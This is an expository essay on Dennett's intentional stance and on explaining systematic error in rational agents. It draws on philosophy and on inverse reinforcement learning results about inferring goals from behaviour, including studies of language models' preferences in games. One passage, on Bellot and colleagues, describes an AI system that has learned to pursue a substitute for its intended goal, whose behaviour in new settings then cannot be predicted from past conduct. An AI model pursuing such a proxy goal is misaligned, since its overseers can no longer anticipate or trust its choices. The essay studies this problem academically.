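# Attributing systematic error to a rational system under the intentional stance

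## Predicting behaviour by assuming rationality

The intentional stance is a method of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe and want, given its situation, and then expects it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, proposed the method in 1971 as a description of how people already understand one another and how they deal with animals and with machines too complicated to follow in detail. The same method can be used to understand a large language model, a neural network that answers questions and carries out tasks in text.

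People and machines also make errors, often systematic ones. A systematic error is a departure from a stated standard that recurs in a pattern, so an observer who has noticed the pattern can predict the next instance. For example, a chess program that brings its queen out too soon in game after game makes a systematic error by the standards of good chess. Such errors are hard to reconcile with a method that begins by assuming the system will do what it should. How hard depends on what the assumption requires and why Dennett thought an interpreter could not do without it.

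### The chess computer and the three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) developed the idea through a single example, a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. A player who knows the program can follow its instructions step by step to work out the computer's reply. This is the design stance. It means predicting a system's behaviour from what its parts or program are supposed to do, on the assumption that they do it. The player might think of the parts as strategy-generators and consequence-testers, or as transistors and switches, but at any level the prediction fails if a part is broken.

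Someone could instead take the physical stance, predicting the chess computer's move from its actual physical state and the laws of nature by tracing the electrical energy through its circuits. This assumes nothing about the machine's purpose or whether it works properly, but it would take an absurd amount of measurement and calculation. People do use the physical stance on computers, but mostly on ones that aren't working, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in or has flood water in it. Ordinary malfunctions are predictable only from the physical stance, since the design stance assumes there are none.

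By 1971, in Dennett's judgement, the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A human opponent could then predict the computer's move only by working out the best one available and expecting the computer to make it. This is the intentional stance, which assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good enough to select the most rational move. "Rational" here means only optimal relative to a set of goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), a set of constraints (the rules and the starting position) and the information the system has, including misinformation. An intentional system is any system whose behaviour an observer can usefully and reliably predict in this way.

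Such predictions can fail because the player doesn't know whether the computer has information about the player's weaknesses, because the position has no single best move, or because the player is worse at chess than the computer. A flaw in the program is a different kind of problem. The player has assumed that the program is well designed, so reasoning about good moves won't reveal the flaw in advance. Dennett compares weak design under the intentional stance to malfunction under the design stance. In both cases, the player can't predict the failure because the stance assumes it won't happen.

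The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it, without contradiction.

### From beliefs and desires to a predicted act

Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) set out the method in steps. The interpreter decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, and then what it ought to want, given its situation and purpose. Finally, the interpreter predicts that the agent will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. The 1971 paper gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. The mouse ought to believe that the cat is on the left and the cheese on the right, and it ought to want food and want to stay alive. The interpreter can therefore predict that it will go right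 without having studied mice in mazes.

Dennett gives rules for deciding which beliefs and desires a system ought to have. The interpreter attributes to it beliefs in all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. Someone sitting in a lecture room could easily learn the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers there, but has no use for the fact and so no belief about it. The interpreter also attributes the obvious desires, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, plus desires for whatever the system takes to be the means to them. The belief rule gives the system slightly too many beliefs, because people forget things. It also leaves out false beliefs, which Dennett says need a special history consisting mainly of true beliefs. For example, a man falsely believes something because he truly believes that Jones told him so, that Jones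 is fairly clever, and that Jones had no wish to deceive him.

The intentional stance often gives only coarse predictions. In a typical chess position, a player has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, and the stance may not narrow the choice further. It will not predict a trader's exact orders, though it may give good grounds for saying that the trader won't buy utilities today. An advantage of coarse predictions is that they don't require physical detail. Dennett imagines an observer who overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone as she learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and asks him to pick up some wine. The observer predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. To predict this from the motions of particles, a physicist would have to calculate every near-collision on the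 road home.

How an interpreter knows what a system ought to believe is less clear than the rules suggest. The philosopher Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, notes that the full answer would have to come from a general normative theory of rationality, related to logic, decision theory and game theory, which Dennett regarded as being in its infancy. In the meantime, interpreters rely on common sense. This hardly matters for chess, because the rules and the aim of the game supply a standard. Elsewhere, two interpreters may disagree about whether an act was an error.

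### Why the interpreter has to assume rationality

If a creature need not believe what follows from its beliefs, attributing the beliefs *p*, *q* and *r* to it has no predictive value. It may hold all three and still do something utterly stupid, so the interpreter cannot rule out any behaviour. The mouse, for example, believes that there is a cat to the left, and that if there is a cat to the left it had better not go left. Those two beliefs yield a prediction only if the mouse draws the conclusion from them. Dennett infers that to assume something is an intentional system is already to assume that it is rational. This assumption is part of what it means to attribute beliefs for the purpose of prediction.

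The argument convincingly shows that an interpreter must assume some inference, but not that the interpreter must assume perfect rationality. A mouse that manages this one step but would fail at a chain of ten is still perfectly predictable in front of the cat. Dennett credits the philosopher John Vickers with a useful way to describe the possibilities. For each system *S*, let *T*<sub>S</sub> be the set of transformations that take *S* from beliefs it has to further beliefs. If *S* were ideally rational, *T*<sub>S</sub> would contain every valid inference. If *T*<sub>S</sub> were empty, *S* would not be a believer at all. The predictive argument excludes the empty set, but every actual creature falls between the two extremes, and Dennett's difficulty is to find a principled reason for treating one intermediate set as the right one.

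Dennett's working answer in *True Believers* is that the interpreter starts by assuming ideal rationality and revises downward as circumstances dictate. The interpreter first assumes that people believe all the implications of their beliefs and no contradictions. Taken literally, this would give everyone infinitely many beliefs, but Dennett points out that the interpreter cares only about the implications that matter to the system's current predicament, such as the one about the cat when the system is a mouse.

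The 1971 paper illustrates a downward revision with a creature that follows modus ponens (the step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B") when thinking about some subjects but not others. The interpreter can replace the general rule with a separate, narrower rule for each subject on which the creature does make the step. The interpreter can still predict the creature's behaviour, but each new imperfection lengthens the list of rules, and the interpreter can rely less on the creature's beliefs, desires and acts fitting together as they ought to. With enough revisions, the list becomes a catalogue of how the creature works. Dennett writes that the interpreter has then dropped the assumption of rationality and is predicting from the design stance, but he does not say how many revisions this takes. Stich distinguishes two readings of Dennett on this point, a hard line that keeps ideal rationality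 fixed and a soft line that lets the interpreter describe a believer with specified defects.

### What an attributed belief is

In 1971 Dennett cared little whether the chess computer "really" has beliefs, since its opponent does the same calculation whether the word used is "beliefs" or "information". By 1981 he was arguing, more boldly, that all there is to being a believer is being a system whose behaviour an observer can reliably predict by the intentional strategy, and that all there is to believing *p* is that the most predictive interpretation of the system includes *p* among its beliefs.

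Dennett does not count everything whose behaviour we can predict this way as a believer. We could correctly predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He excludes the lectern because this attribution gives no predictive power that anyone lacked before. He also argues that belief is more than a product of observers being too slow to do the physics, because the intentional stance picks out regularities that exist whether or not anyone looks for them. He imagines Martians who can calculate the motion of every particle on Wall Street and so foresee exactly how a broker's fingers will move while ordering 500 shares of General Motors. If they see no more than that, they miss the fact that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

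In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made the claim more exact by using the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. Take a picture of 900 dots, each black or white. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, a shorter message can give the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. On this definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if the pattern contains errors. When the exact position of the stray dots doesn't matter, a description such as "bars, with 25 per cent noise" is good enough. Beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in behaviour. They compress an enormous amount of physical detail, with some noise left over.

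This is the view Dennett calls mild realism. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a stronger view, that beliefs are structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. Dennett thought some version of the inner language might well turn out to exist, but that this would be a separate empirical discovery and the pattern in behaviour would be just as real without it. Stich retells Dennett's thought experiment about a woman, Mary, and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes copy Mary's as closely as you like, while Sally produces the same actions by quite different computations. All of Mary's beliefs and desires apply to both robots and predict their actions equally well. Dennett concedes, however, that Sally's delays and errors may not match Mary's. This is a large concession for a theory of error, because an interpreter who wanted to anticipate Mary's characteristic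 mistakes would do better to study Ruth than Sally, and the attributed beliefs don't distinguish the two robots.

When someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs or to be deceiving themselves, the rules of attribution may not yield a stable answer about what they believe. A realist like Fodor would say that the person has some definite belief which the method fails to detect. Under Dennett's mild realism, there is no fact of the matter in such cases about exactly what the person believes.

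The chess program that brings its queen out early also comes from Dennett. In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) quotes Dennett's report of a program designer who said of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board, yet nothing in the program amounted to a sentence saying that the queen should come out early. Cummins sketches how this could happen in a program that considers its pieces from the least valuable upward and turns to the queen only when no lesser piece has an acceptable move. The program's scoring rewards aggressive moves, which suits the middle of a game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the lesser pieces fail the test and the search reaches the queen too soon.

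Cummins accepts that such descriptions are common and useful but doubts that they report beliefs. He argues that a belief must be usable as a premise in reasoning and open to assessment against evidence, and that no state of this program with that content meets either condition. The dispute matters in practice because evidence can change a belief, but an order of search changes only if somebody rewrites it.

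### Four ways of going wrong

A commuter can miss the same train in four ways. She can have a false belief based on good evidence, because the official timetable has a misprint. She can make a one-off slip, such as turning right out of her front door instead of left, for the only time, because a phone call distracted her. She can make a systematic error, such as allowing twenty minutes every Friday to walk a longer route that has always taken her thirty. Or she can suffer a breakdown, such as a fever so high that she cannot find the door.

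The intentional stance can easily account for her late arrival on Monday. She acted sensibly on what the misprint led her to believe, and an interpreter who knew of the misprint would have predicted that she would be late. The misprint has the same role here as Jones.

Nobody could have predicted what she did on Tuesday from her beliefs and desires, but an interpreter can allow for some such lapses across a large number of cases. Dennett offers to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. The margin allows for those who mishear, are being difficult or make a slip of the tongue. He can't tell which ones they will be, and he doesn't need to. The fever is like the flood water in the computer, because the interpreter has to explain its effects by looking at her body, and her beliefs and desires play no part in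 the explanation.

Her Friday error is harder to explain. There is no misprint, she is in good health, and the error is too regular to be a slip. Under the rule for attributing beliefs, she should believe that the walk takes thirty minutes, because this fact matters to her and she has experienced it many times. She also wants to catch the train, so if she is rational, she will leave ten minutes earlier. The stance therefore predicts that she will catch it. That prediction is wrong every week, and a neighbour who has merely watched her go by predicts her behaviour better.

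In *Real Patterns* Dennett describes two gamblers. Jones bets on a simple pattern and allows for a high rate of error. Brown has found an order in what Jones writes off as noise, and allows for an error rate of perhaps 5 per cent, but has to do far more laborious calculation. Both make money, and Dennett sees no need to declare one of them wrong. Jones's policy is reasonable for an interpreter who only wants to win on average. It is inadequate for one who wants to understand systematic errors, because these belong to the part of the noise in which Brown has found an order. Brown can use that order to predict, but it remains unsettled whether he is then still describing a rational agent or has begun to describe a mechanism.

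The early queen example puts two of Dennett's principles in conflict. He ties what a system believes to the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour, and including the belief "it should get its queen out early" improves predictions of this program. But his fundamental rule is to attribute the beliefs a system ought to have. No competent chess player ought to have this belief, and no one like Jones is responsible for the program having it.

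## Revising beliefs and goals when a prediction fails

If an interpreter predicts that a commuter will catch her train and she misses it every Friday, the interpreter can revise the beliefs or goals attributed to her instead of concluding that she is irrational. She may not know how long the walk takes, or she may care less about catching that train than the interpreter supposed. Either explanation would make her lateness reasonable.

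### What people adjust first

Dennett observed in 1971 that when someone does something unexpected, people revise their assumptions about him in a regular order. They first look for a gap in what he knows or has perceived, such as not having heard or not knowing English. They may also suppose that he weighs his goals differently. They question his rationality only if neither change explains what he did. In extreme cases they abandon the intentional stance and rely on whatever patterns they have noticed in his behavior. Dennett mentions an asylum attendant managing an "obsessively countersuggestive" patient, one who does the opposite of what anyone suggests. The attendant might get the patient to the dinner table by telling him to stay away from it.

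Dennett describes this order of revision as a habit, but it is also a sensible policy, because the interpreter can change one attributed belief and keep the rest of the interpretation. If the commuter doesn't know how long the walk takes, the interpreter can expect her to leave earlier once somebody tells her. If she instead reasons badly about time, the interpreter has to find out how, and which other predictions about her are unreliable.

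The interpreter can't assume the commuter was ignorant whenever it is convenient. If a man stood by, awake and watching, while someone loaded a gun, nobody will accept his claim that he didn't know it was loaded unless he has an extraordinary explanation. Dennett uses this case to show how reluctant people are to believe that someone has missed what was in plain view. The commuter has walked her route on dozens of Fridays, so a claim that she was ignorant would also need an extraordinary explanation.

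A false belief needs an explanation of how it arose, which Dennett calls a "special genealogy". False beliefs grow out of mostly true ones. For example, a man might falsely believe that there is a snake on the barstool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one there, that he is sitting in a bar, and that the stool is less than a yard away. The error must have a source, perhaps a hallucination, a trick of the light, a failing memory or a fraud. But the man reasons sensibly from it, so the interpreter can predict that he will back away from the stool. One error usually doesn't spread far. Dennett supposes for argument's sake that Democritus's whole physics was false, and notes that he would still have been right about which house he lived in and what to look for in a good pair of sandals. Strange or harmful desires also need a special explanation of how they arose.

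A visual illusion shows how well this first revision can account for a systematic error. Dennett used one against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who hoped to predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs. In the example, an experimenter rewards a man for pressing the button under the longer of two pictured objects, such as pencils. The experimenter then shows him the Müller-Lyer figure, in which a line with fins splaying outward from its ends looks longer than a line of the same length with arrowheads. The experimenter has shortened the finned line slightly, so that there is a right answer. The man will pick the finned line because it still looks longer, as anyone who thinks of him as acting on a belief would expect. If he had just learned to pick whichever object is longer, he would be immune to the illusion.

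The man makes the same error every time he sees the figure, and so do other people. The interpreter can still treat him as rational, because he acts sensibly given how the lines look to him. But the interpreter can't infer from the rationality assumption that fins make a line look longer. Someone has to discover that by studying vision or by showing people the figure. The interpreter can check the diagnosis by giving the man a ruler. Because evidence can remove a false belief, he should then press the other button, even though the lines look the same as before. The commuter, by contrast, still leaves home at the same time after years of thirty-minute walks, which counts against the idea that she is merely misinformed.

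### The circle of belief and desire

Interpreters attribute beliefs and desires together, and each attribution depends on the other. A man standing under a tree seems to believe that it is raining, but only if the interpreter assumes that he wants to stay dry. He also seems to want to stay dry, but only if the interpreter assumes he believes that the tree will shelter him. If he says that it will, his answer is good evidence that he believes it only if he wants to tell the truth.

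Which beliefs an interpreter attributes to someone depends on which desires the interpreter attributes, and vice versa. Dennett took this circle from earlier debates about defining belief by behaviour. An interpreter who refused ever to be wrong could exploit it. If a man stands under a tree in sunshine, the interpreter can say he mistakenly thinks it is raining. If he walks out into a downpour, the interpreter can say he enjoys getting wet. Any act can then be described as rational, so the assumption of rationality no longer rules anything out. Skinner suspected that all explanations by belief and desire have this fault. He thought they fitted the data too easily, like the claim by Molière's doctor that a powder sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue.

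Any attribution must let the interpreter predict something that the interpreter did not already know. The lectern is the extreme case of failing this test, and Dennett excludes it because saying that it "wants" to stay at the centre of the civilised world gives the interpreter no new predictions. Suppose someone says that the commuter secretly wants to miss the Friday train. That would explain why she is late, but it also implies that she won't run the last hundred yards, won't pay for a taxi when she is behind, and won't mind when the doors close. If she runs every week and swears at the doors, the attribution has failed. Its defender could add that she wants to *look* as if she wanted the train, but would then need to draw a new prediction from that claim.

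Dennett thought that the circle breaks in the long run, because people's actions and assertions generally show what they believe. In the 1971 paper he names three constraints on a set of attributions: the creature's demonstrable needs for survival, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. An interpreter can observe the needs and the regularities, but the assumption of good design is the rationality assumption again, which is in doubt when the error is systematic.

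He also allowed that two different sets of beliefs and desires might predict one person equally well, though he thought the possibility negligible in practice for anything as complicated as a human being. He cited the computer scientist John McCarthy's analogy with code-breaking, in which the longer the coded message, the smaller the chance that two unrelated decipherings will both make sense of it. The analogy is reassuring if the code-breaker knows what sort of language the message is written in, but an interpreter who knows neither what an agent wants nor how well it reasons is worse off.

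### Why behaviour alone does not fix a goal

Computer scientists met the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for making programs learn what people want by watching what they do. The program uses an agent's choices to infer a *reward function*, a table of how much the agent values each act in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that choices alone cannot determine the reward function when the agent may be irrational in unknown ways.

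Armstrong and Mindermann's proof needs only a policy, a reward function and a planner. The *policy*, π, lists what the agent does in every possible situation. The reward function, *R*, gives each act in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The *planner*, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all of the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. A planner and a reward function explain the agent if *p*(*R*) = π. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know the whole policy in advance, so the observer can predict every act.

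Every reward function *R* fits the observed behaviour π perfectly when paired with a planner that ignores *R* and always produces π. A man who eats breakfast every morning may therefore want breakfast, or he may want to starve and have a planner that makes him eat regardless.

The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write out both the planner and the reward function. Any pair that explains the agent must contain enough information to reproduce π, since running the planner on the reward function does exactly that. So no pair can be much simpler than π itself. But anyone who has π can build three absurd pairs from it with a few extra lines of code:

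- The agent has no goal, and its planner blindly produces π.
- The agent wants exactly what it does. Each act it performs has a reward of 1, every other act has a reward of 0, and the planner picks the highest reward.
- The agent hates exactly what it does. The rewards are reversed, and the planner picks the lowest.

These are close to the simplest possible explanations. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe the agent's biases. For example, people will pay more for goods after thinking of an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are longer but call this a conjecture, partly because nobody has formally defined a sensible explanation. The length of a program also depends on the programming language,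 and somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, briefly.

Simplicity has a further weakness that doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing every value in the sensible pair's reward function, and reversing the planner so that it treats good as bad, leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. An observer guided by simplicity therefore can't tell what a person wants from its exact opposite. Whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes that action at least half as bad as the worst mistake available.

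An agent that wants exactly what it does is a mathematical version of Dennett's lectern, and the lectern test, which asks whether attributing beliefs and desires improves prediction, counts somewhat against it. A real interpreter sees only part of the policy. A reward table built from the acts already seen has no entry for tomorrow's, while an interpreter who says that a man wants breakfast can predict where he will go when the kitchen is locked. But the test can't rule out the reversed pair, in which the man has the opposite desires and always acts against them, because it makes the same predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports Dennett's claim that the interpreter has to *assume* rationality, since it shows that some such assumption must come from outside the behaviour.

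### Ninety choices out of a hundred

Suppose a child chooses a hundred times between box A, which holds two sweets, and box B, which holds one. She takes A ninety times. A standard model of imperfect choice gives the probability of taking A as

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

where *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> are the values of the boxes to her and β measures how closely her choices follow those values. If β is zero she might as well toss a coin. If it is very large she nearly always takes the box she values more. To get a probability of 0.9, the product β(*u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub>) must equal the natural logarithm of 9, which is about 2.2.

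She could be a *noisy seeker* of A, who wants the fuller box but picks B by mistake one time in ten. Each sweet is worth 1 to her, so A is better than B by 1, and β is 2.2. She could equally be a *perverse seeker* of B. Each sweet is then worth −1 to her, so B is better by 1, but β is −2.2 and she tends to take whatever she values less. The two minus signs cancel, so she still picks A nine times in ten. Or she could have a *habit* and no goal, and pick box A nine times in ten whatever it contains. All three descriptions give the same probability to any given sequence of choices, and a 13 per cent chance of exactly ninety As, so no statistical treatment of those hundred trials can favour one over another.

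Even if the interpreter settles on the noisy seeker, the strength of her desire remains open. Sweets worth 2 each with a β of 1.1 would give the same product, so the interpreter can't tell a careless child who loves sweets from a careful one who quite likes them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the same ambiguity as a hazard for learning programs, because an agent that is noisier than the program assumes looks exactly like one with a scaled-down reward.

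Changing what is in the boxes produces new evidence:

| Description | A holds 2, B holds 1 | A holds 1, B holds 2 | A holds 3, B holds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy seeker | takes A 90% of the time | takes A 10% | takes A 99% |
| Perverse seeker | takes A 90% | takes A 10% | takes A 99% |
| Habit | takes A 90% | takes A 90% | takes A 90% |

Swapping the boxes' contents is enough to distinguish the habit from the other explanations. The habit could be redescribed as reaching for the fuller box, and more reliably the fuller it is, but that amounts to saying that she likes sweets. The noisy and perverse seekers match in every column, and would still match however many columns the experimenter added. Only an assumption can separate them, such as that people usually choose what they value more, which in the model means not allowing β to be negative.

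The first of Dennett's revisions also allows that the child wants the single sweet and believes it is in box A. The experimenter can test this by letting her look inside. If she still takes A after looking, a false belief about the contents no longer explains her choice.

If the ten exceptions all came in the first fifteen trials, she was probably still learning what the boxes held, and the figure of 90 per cent does not describe a settled disposition. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for inferring the preferences of imperfect people assumed that those people's policies stay fixed. Or perhaps she made no errors at all, because on those ten occasions the sweet in B was a chocolate and the experimenter recorded only the number of sweets.

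### How much missing information is too much

Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) based a method on that last possibility in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, doctors correctly give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. The hospital's data omit blood pressure, so a program that learns from the data may infer that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose wrongly 25 per cent of the time.

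Benac and colleagues look for the *smallest* amount of hidden information that would make the recorded choices close to optimal. Their method first finds the reward function that best explains the choices from the recorded facts alone. It then adjusts the rewards for each patient's history, keeping the total size of the adjustments as small as possible. With unlimited hidden information, the method could make any behaviour look optimal by giving each doctor a secret reason for each act, which would bring back the circle of belief and desire. The method measures how much hidden information Dennett's first revision requires, so an interpreter can decide when it requires too much. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are experts and do not show that the hidden information exists.

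### What varied situations can and cannot settle

Even when we assume that an agent plans well, different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behaviour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model omits part of the situation, the inferred reward can include the effects of the traveller's beliefs and constraints. If a driver avoids a bridge because she thinks it is closed, an analyst using such a model would conclude that she dislikes bridges. One remedy is to study cases where the goal is obvious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a player serving in a game, where the analyst can set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The player's choices then reveal something about her beliefs. Similarly, Dennett's interpreter can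 assume that a chess player wants to win and use the player's moves to learn about the player's beliefs.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proved that, for a class of yes-or-no decisions, an observer can identify a chooser's preferences more easily when the chooser is less certain of the facts. The result can also hold for choosers who decide imperfectly. For example, a doctor who is sure of a diagnosis reveals little about how she weighs a missed illness against a needless operation. Her choice reveals more when the evidence is balanced, because it then depends on that weighing.

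Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an interpreter who starts from Dennett's position can infer from observing a system. They assume that an AI system maximises a known measure of success and has learned the true effects of its actions in the setting where it was trained. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and the observer knows how patients fared under each. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the observer has seen but recommend opposite treatments. So the observer can't predict which treatment the system will choose, even though its goal is known and its reasoning is perfect.

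Watching the system in more settings narrows the range of possible models, and sometimes rules out a choice altogether, but only if the observer knows or can assume something about the goal. Bellot and colleagues show that if the system has learned to pursue a substitute for the intended measure, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, its past behaviour puts no limit on what it will prefer in the new setting. If the observer can assume that the substitute nearly always registers success when the intended measure does, past behaviour sets some limits, though looser ones than if the goal were known.

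### Speech, design and shared assumptions

People often agree about what others want and when they are being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational conduct. Software designers have to write such assumptions down. *AutoToM* (2025), a system that uses a language model to infer people's mental states, includes an instruction that an action inconsistent with a person's belief is very unlikely unless the person's goal is to hinder someone else. Without some such rule, the program would have no basis for inferring that a person is trying to help rather than hinder.

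Asking the child what she wants would seem quicker, but her answer helps only if the interpreter assumes that she isn't also perverse in what she says. A child who perversely takes the box she doesn't want might also say it is the one she wants. It is reasonable to assume that children don't do this. Dennett thought an interpreter can normally take what speakers say as the best evidence of what they believe, because a practice of speaking in which most assertions were false could not have evolved. Speech helps less when someone has reasoned badly and contradicts herself. The interpreter must then doubt either her words or her rationality, and Dennett found no stable way to choose.

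Another way to decide whether to revise the belief or the goal is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and only four tens can beat her, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls. Her call fits two goals that are exact opposites for this hand. She may want Bob's money and expect to win, going by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose, going by his confidence. If Alice were a program, an observer who knew what its labels stood for could read which estimate she used. If she were human, the observer would wait to see what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but only because people already make many normative assumptions.

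### Building the bias into the model

An interpreter who suspects a particular bias can include it in the description and infer it along with the goal. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for temptation. It represents temptation by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + *kd*, where *d* is the delay and *k* is the strength of the bias. If *k* is 1 and *d* is in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. A month ahead, the order is reversed, because $100 after 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 after 31 days is worth $3.44. Someone with this bias will plan to wait for the $110 but take the $100 when the day comes.

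In one example, Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Her behaviour makes no sense if she wanted doughnuts all along, because another branch was nearer, or if she wanted the café all along, because she didn't go there. It does make sense if she preferred the café at a distance and failed to foresee how the doughnuts would affect her at close range. Beth has the same weakness but knows it, and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Given data on an agent who ended up with doughnuts on two days out of three and took the long way round to the café on the third, the model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent really preferring the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

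Of fifty people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent also chose the café. With a margin of seven points either way, this doesn't show that most people agree with the model, but it does show that many weren't simply counting doughnuts.

Two other experiments in the paper bear directly on Dennett's order of revision, although Evans and colleagues did not design them for that purpose. When people knew nothing about Alice's knowledge or tastes, their explanations mentioned a false belief or a plain preference ("He did not know there was a closer location") more often than temptation. A separate group, told that the walker knew the area and had gone to the café twice before, rated temptation highest. They were willing to find a fault in the planning once ignorance and odd tastes had been ruled out. In the model, temptation explains the walk only if the café is better than the doughnuts by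 a fairly narrow margin, so without further evidence it is the less probable explanation. This may explain the order without assuming any special reluctance to call people irrational.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, applied the same approach to three language models playing games about shared money and a shared environment. A low contribution to the common pot could mean that a player cares little about its partner or that it fails to look ahead, so they estimated the player's preferences together with five departures from ideal choice: inconsistency, discounting of the future, looking only one step ahead, repeating the last move, and random lapses. They varied the stakes and the partner's strategy across 500 scenarios for each game, so that different preferences would favour different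 moves. Their starting probabilities favoured consistent, far-sighted choice, and the estimates moved away from it only as the evidence required, which is a numerical form of Dennett's presumption of rationality. Like Evans and colleagues, they also ruled out the perverse seeker by not allowing β to be negative.

The results pass the lectern test because allowing for flaws improved predictions of choices that Abels and colleagues had held back, and a description fitted to one game kept some of its predictive value in the others. But the preferences they found differed between settings. All three models valued a partner's money about as much as their own in standard questionnaire-style choices, but gave it almost no weight in the games.

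Instructions did not remove the ambiguity either. When the researchers told the models to care only about the environment, the average weight they inferred for it, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.99 in a game about preventing a collective loss and 0.42 in a game about a resource that players could exhaust. The models may have followed the instruction less faithfully in the second game. Or they may have had the same goal in both games but misjudged which moves would protect the resource, in a way that the five listed flaws do not cover.

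## The hard line: keeping the ideal of rationality fixed

Suppose the interpreter has tried every reasonable change to the beliefs and goals attributed to the commuter, and none makes her behavior rational. The commuter knows that the walk takes thirty minutes and wants to catch the train, but every Friday she allows twenty. The hard line keeps the ideal of rationality fixed, so an interpreter can't describe her error in terms of belief and desire. Anyone who wants to explain or predict it has to move to the design stance or the physical stance.

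Stich named the hard line in 1981 and pieced it together from remarks Dennett had made over ten years. Dennett had never set it out as a doctrine, and Stich thought Dennett often held the hard and soft lines in the same paper. An ideally rational system believes everything its beliefs imply, every truth of logic and no contradictions, and it wants only what it ought to want. Stich objects that a notion of belief that fits only such a system can't describe people's mistakes or how they learn to stop making them.

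Dennett also had a moral reason for keeping belief separate from the details of how people's minds work. He wanted to protect the idea that people are responsible agents from whatever psychologists and brain scientists might discover. If having a belief meant running a particular program, scientists might find that no two people run the same program, and therefore that no two people share a belief. An interpreter who takes the intentional stance makes no claim about programs, so they could still attribute the same belief to people whose programs differ. But people's characteristic errors probably depend on how their minds work, and an interpreter who says nothing about that will have trouble explaining those errors.

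### Contradictions and lapses

Stich relies heavily on a passage from the 1971 paper about people who contradict themselves. A club treasurer, for example, might say that the club has no debts and, a few minutes later, that it still owes the printer. An interpreter who insists that the treasurer is rational has to conclude that he didn't mean one of these statements, while one who takes him at his word has to attribute contradictory beliefs to him. Dennett thought neither position was stable. He argued that intentional explanation assumes good design, so "there is no coherent intentional description of such an impasse."

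He later added an argument, which Stich also quotes, that any evidence for one of the two attributions is evidence against the other. If the treasurer writes the printer a cheque, that is equally good evidence that he believes the club owes money and that he doesn't believe it is free of debt. The argument is persuasive if the interpreter looks at a single act, but less so if the treasurer pays the printer on Monday and on Tuesday cancels a fund-raising dinner on the grounds that the club has no debts. The interpreter then has evidence for each belief from a different occasion, and it is fairly accurate to say that the treasurer believes both and hasn't put them together.

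Stich answers that Dennett uses "intentional description" in two senses. If it means a description of an ideally rational system, then by definition no such description fits a man who contradicts himself. If it means the ordinary practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, the claim is false, since nobody finds it incoherent to say that a man has miscalculated his bank balance.

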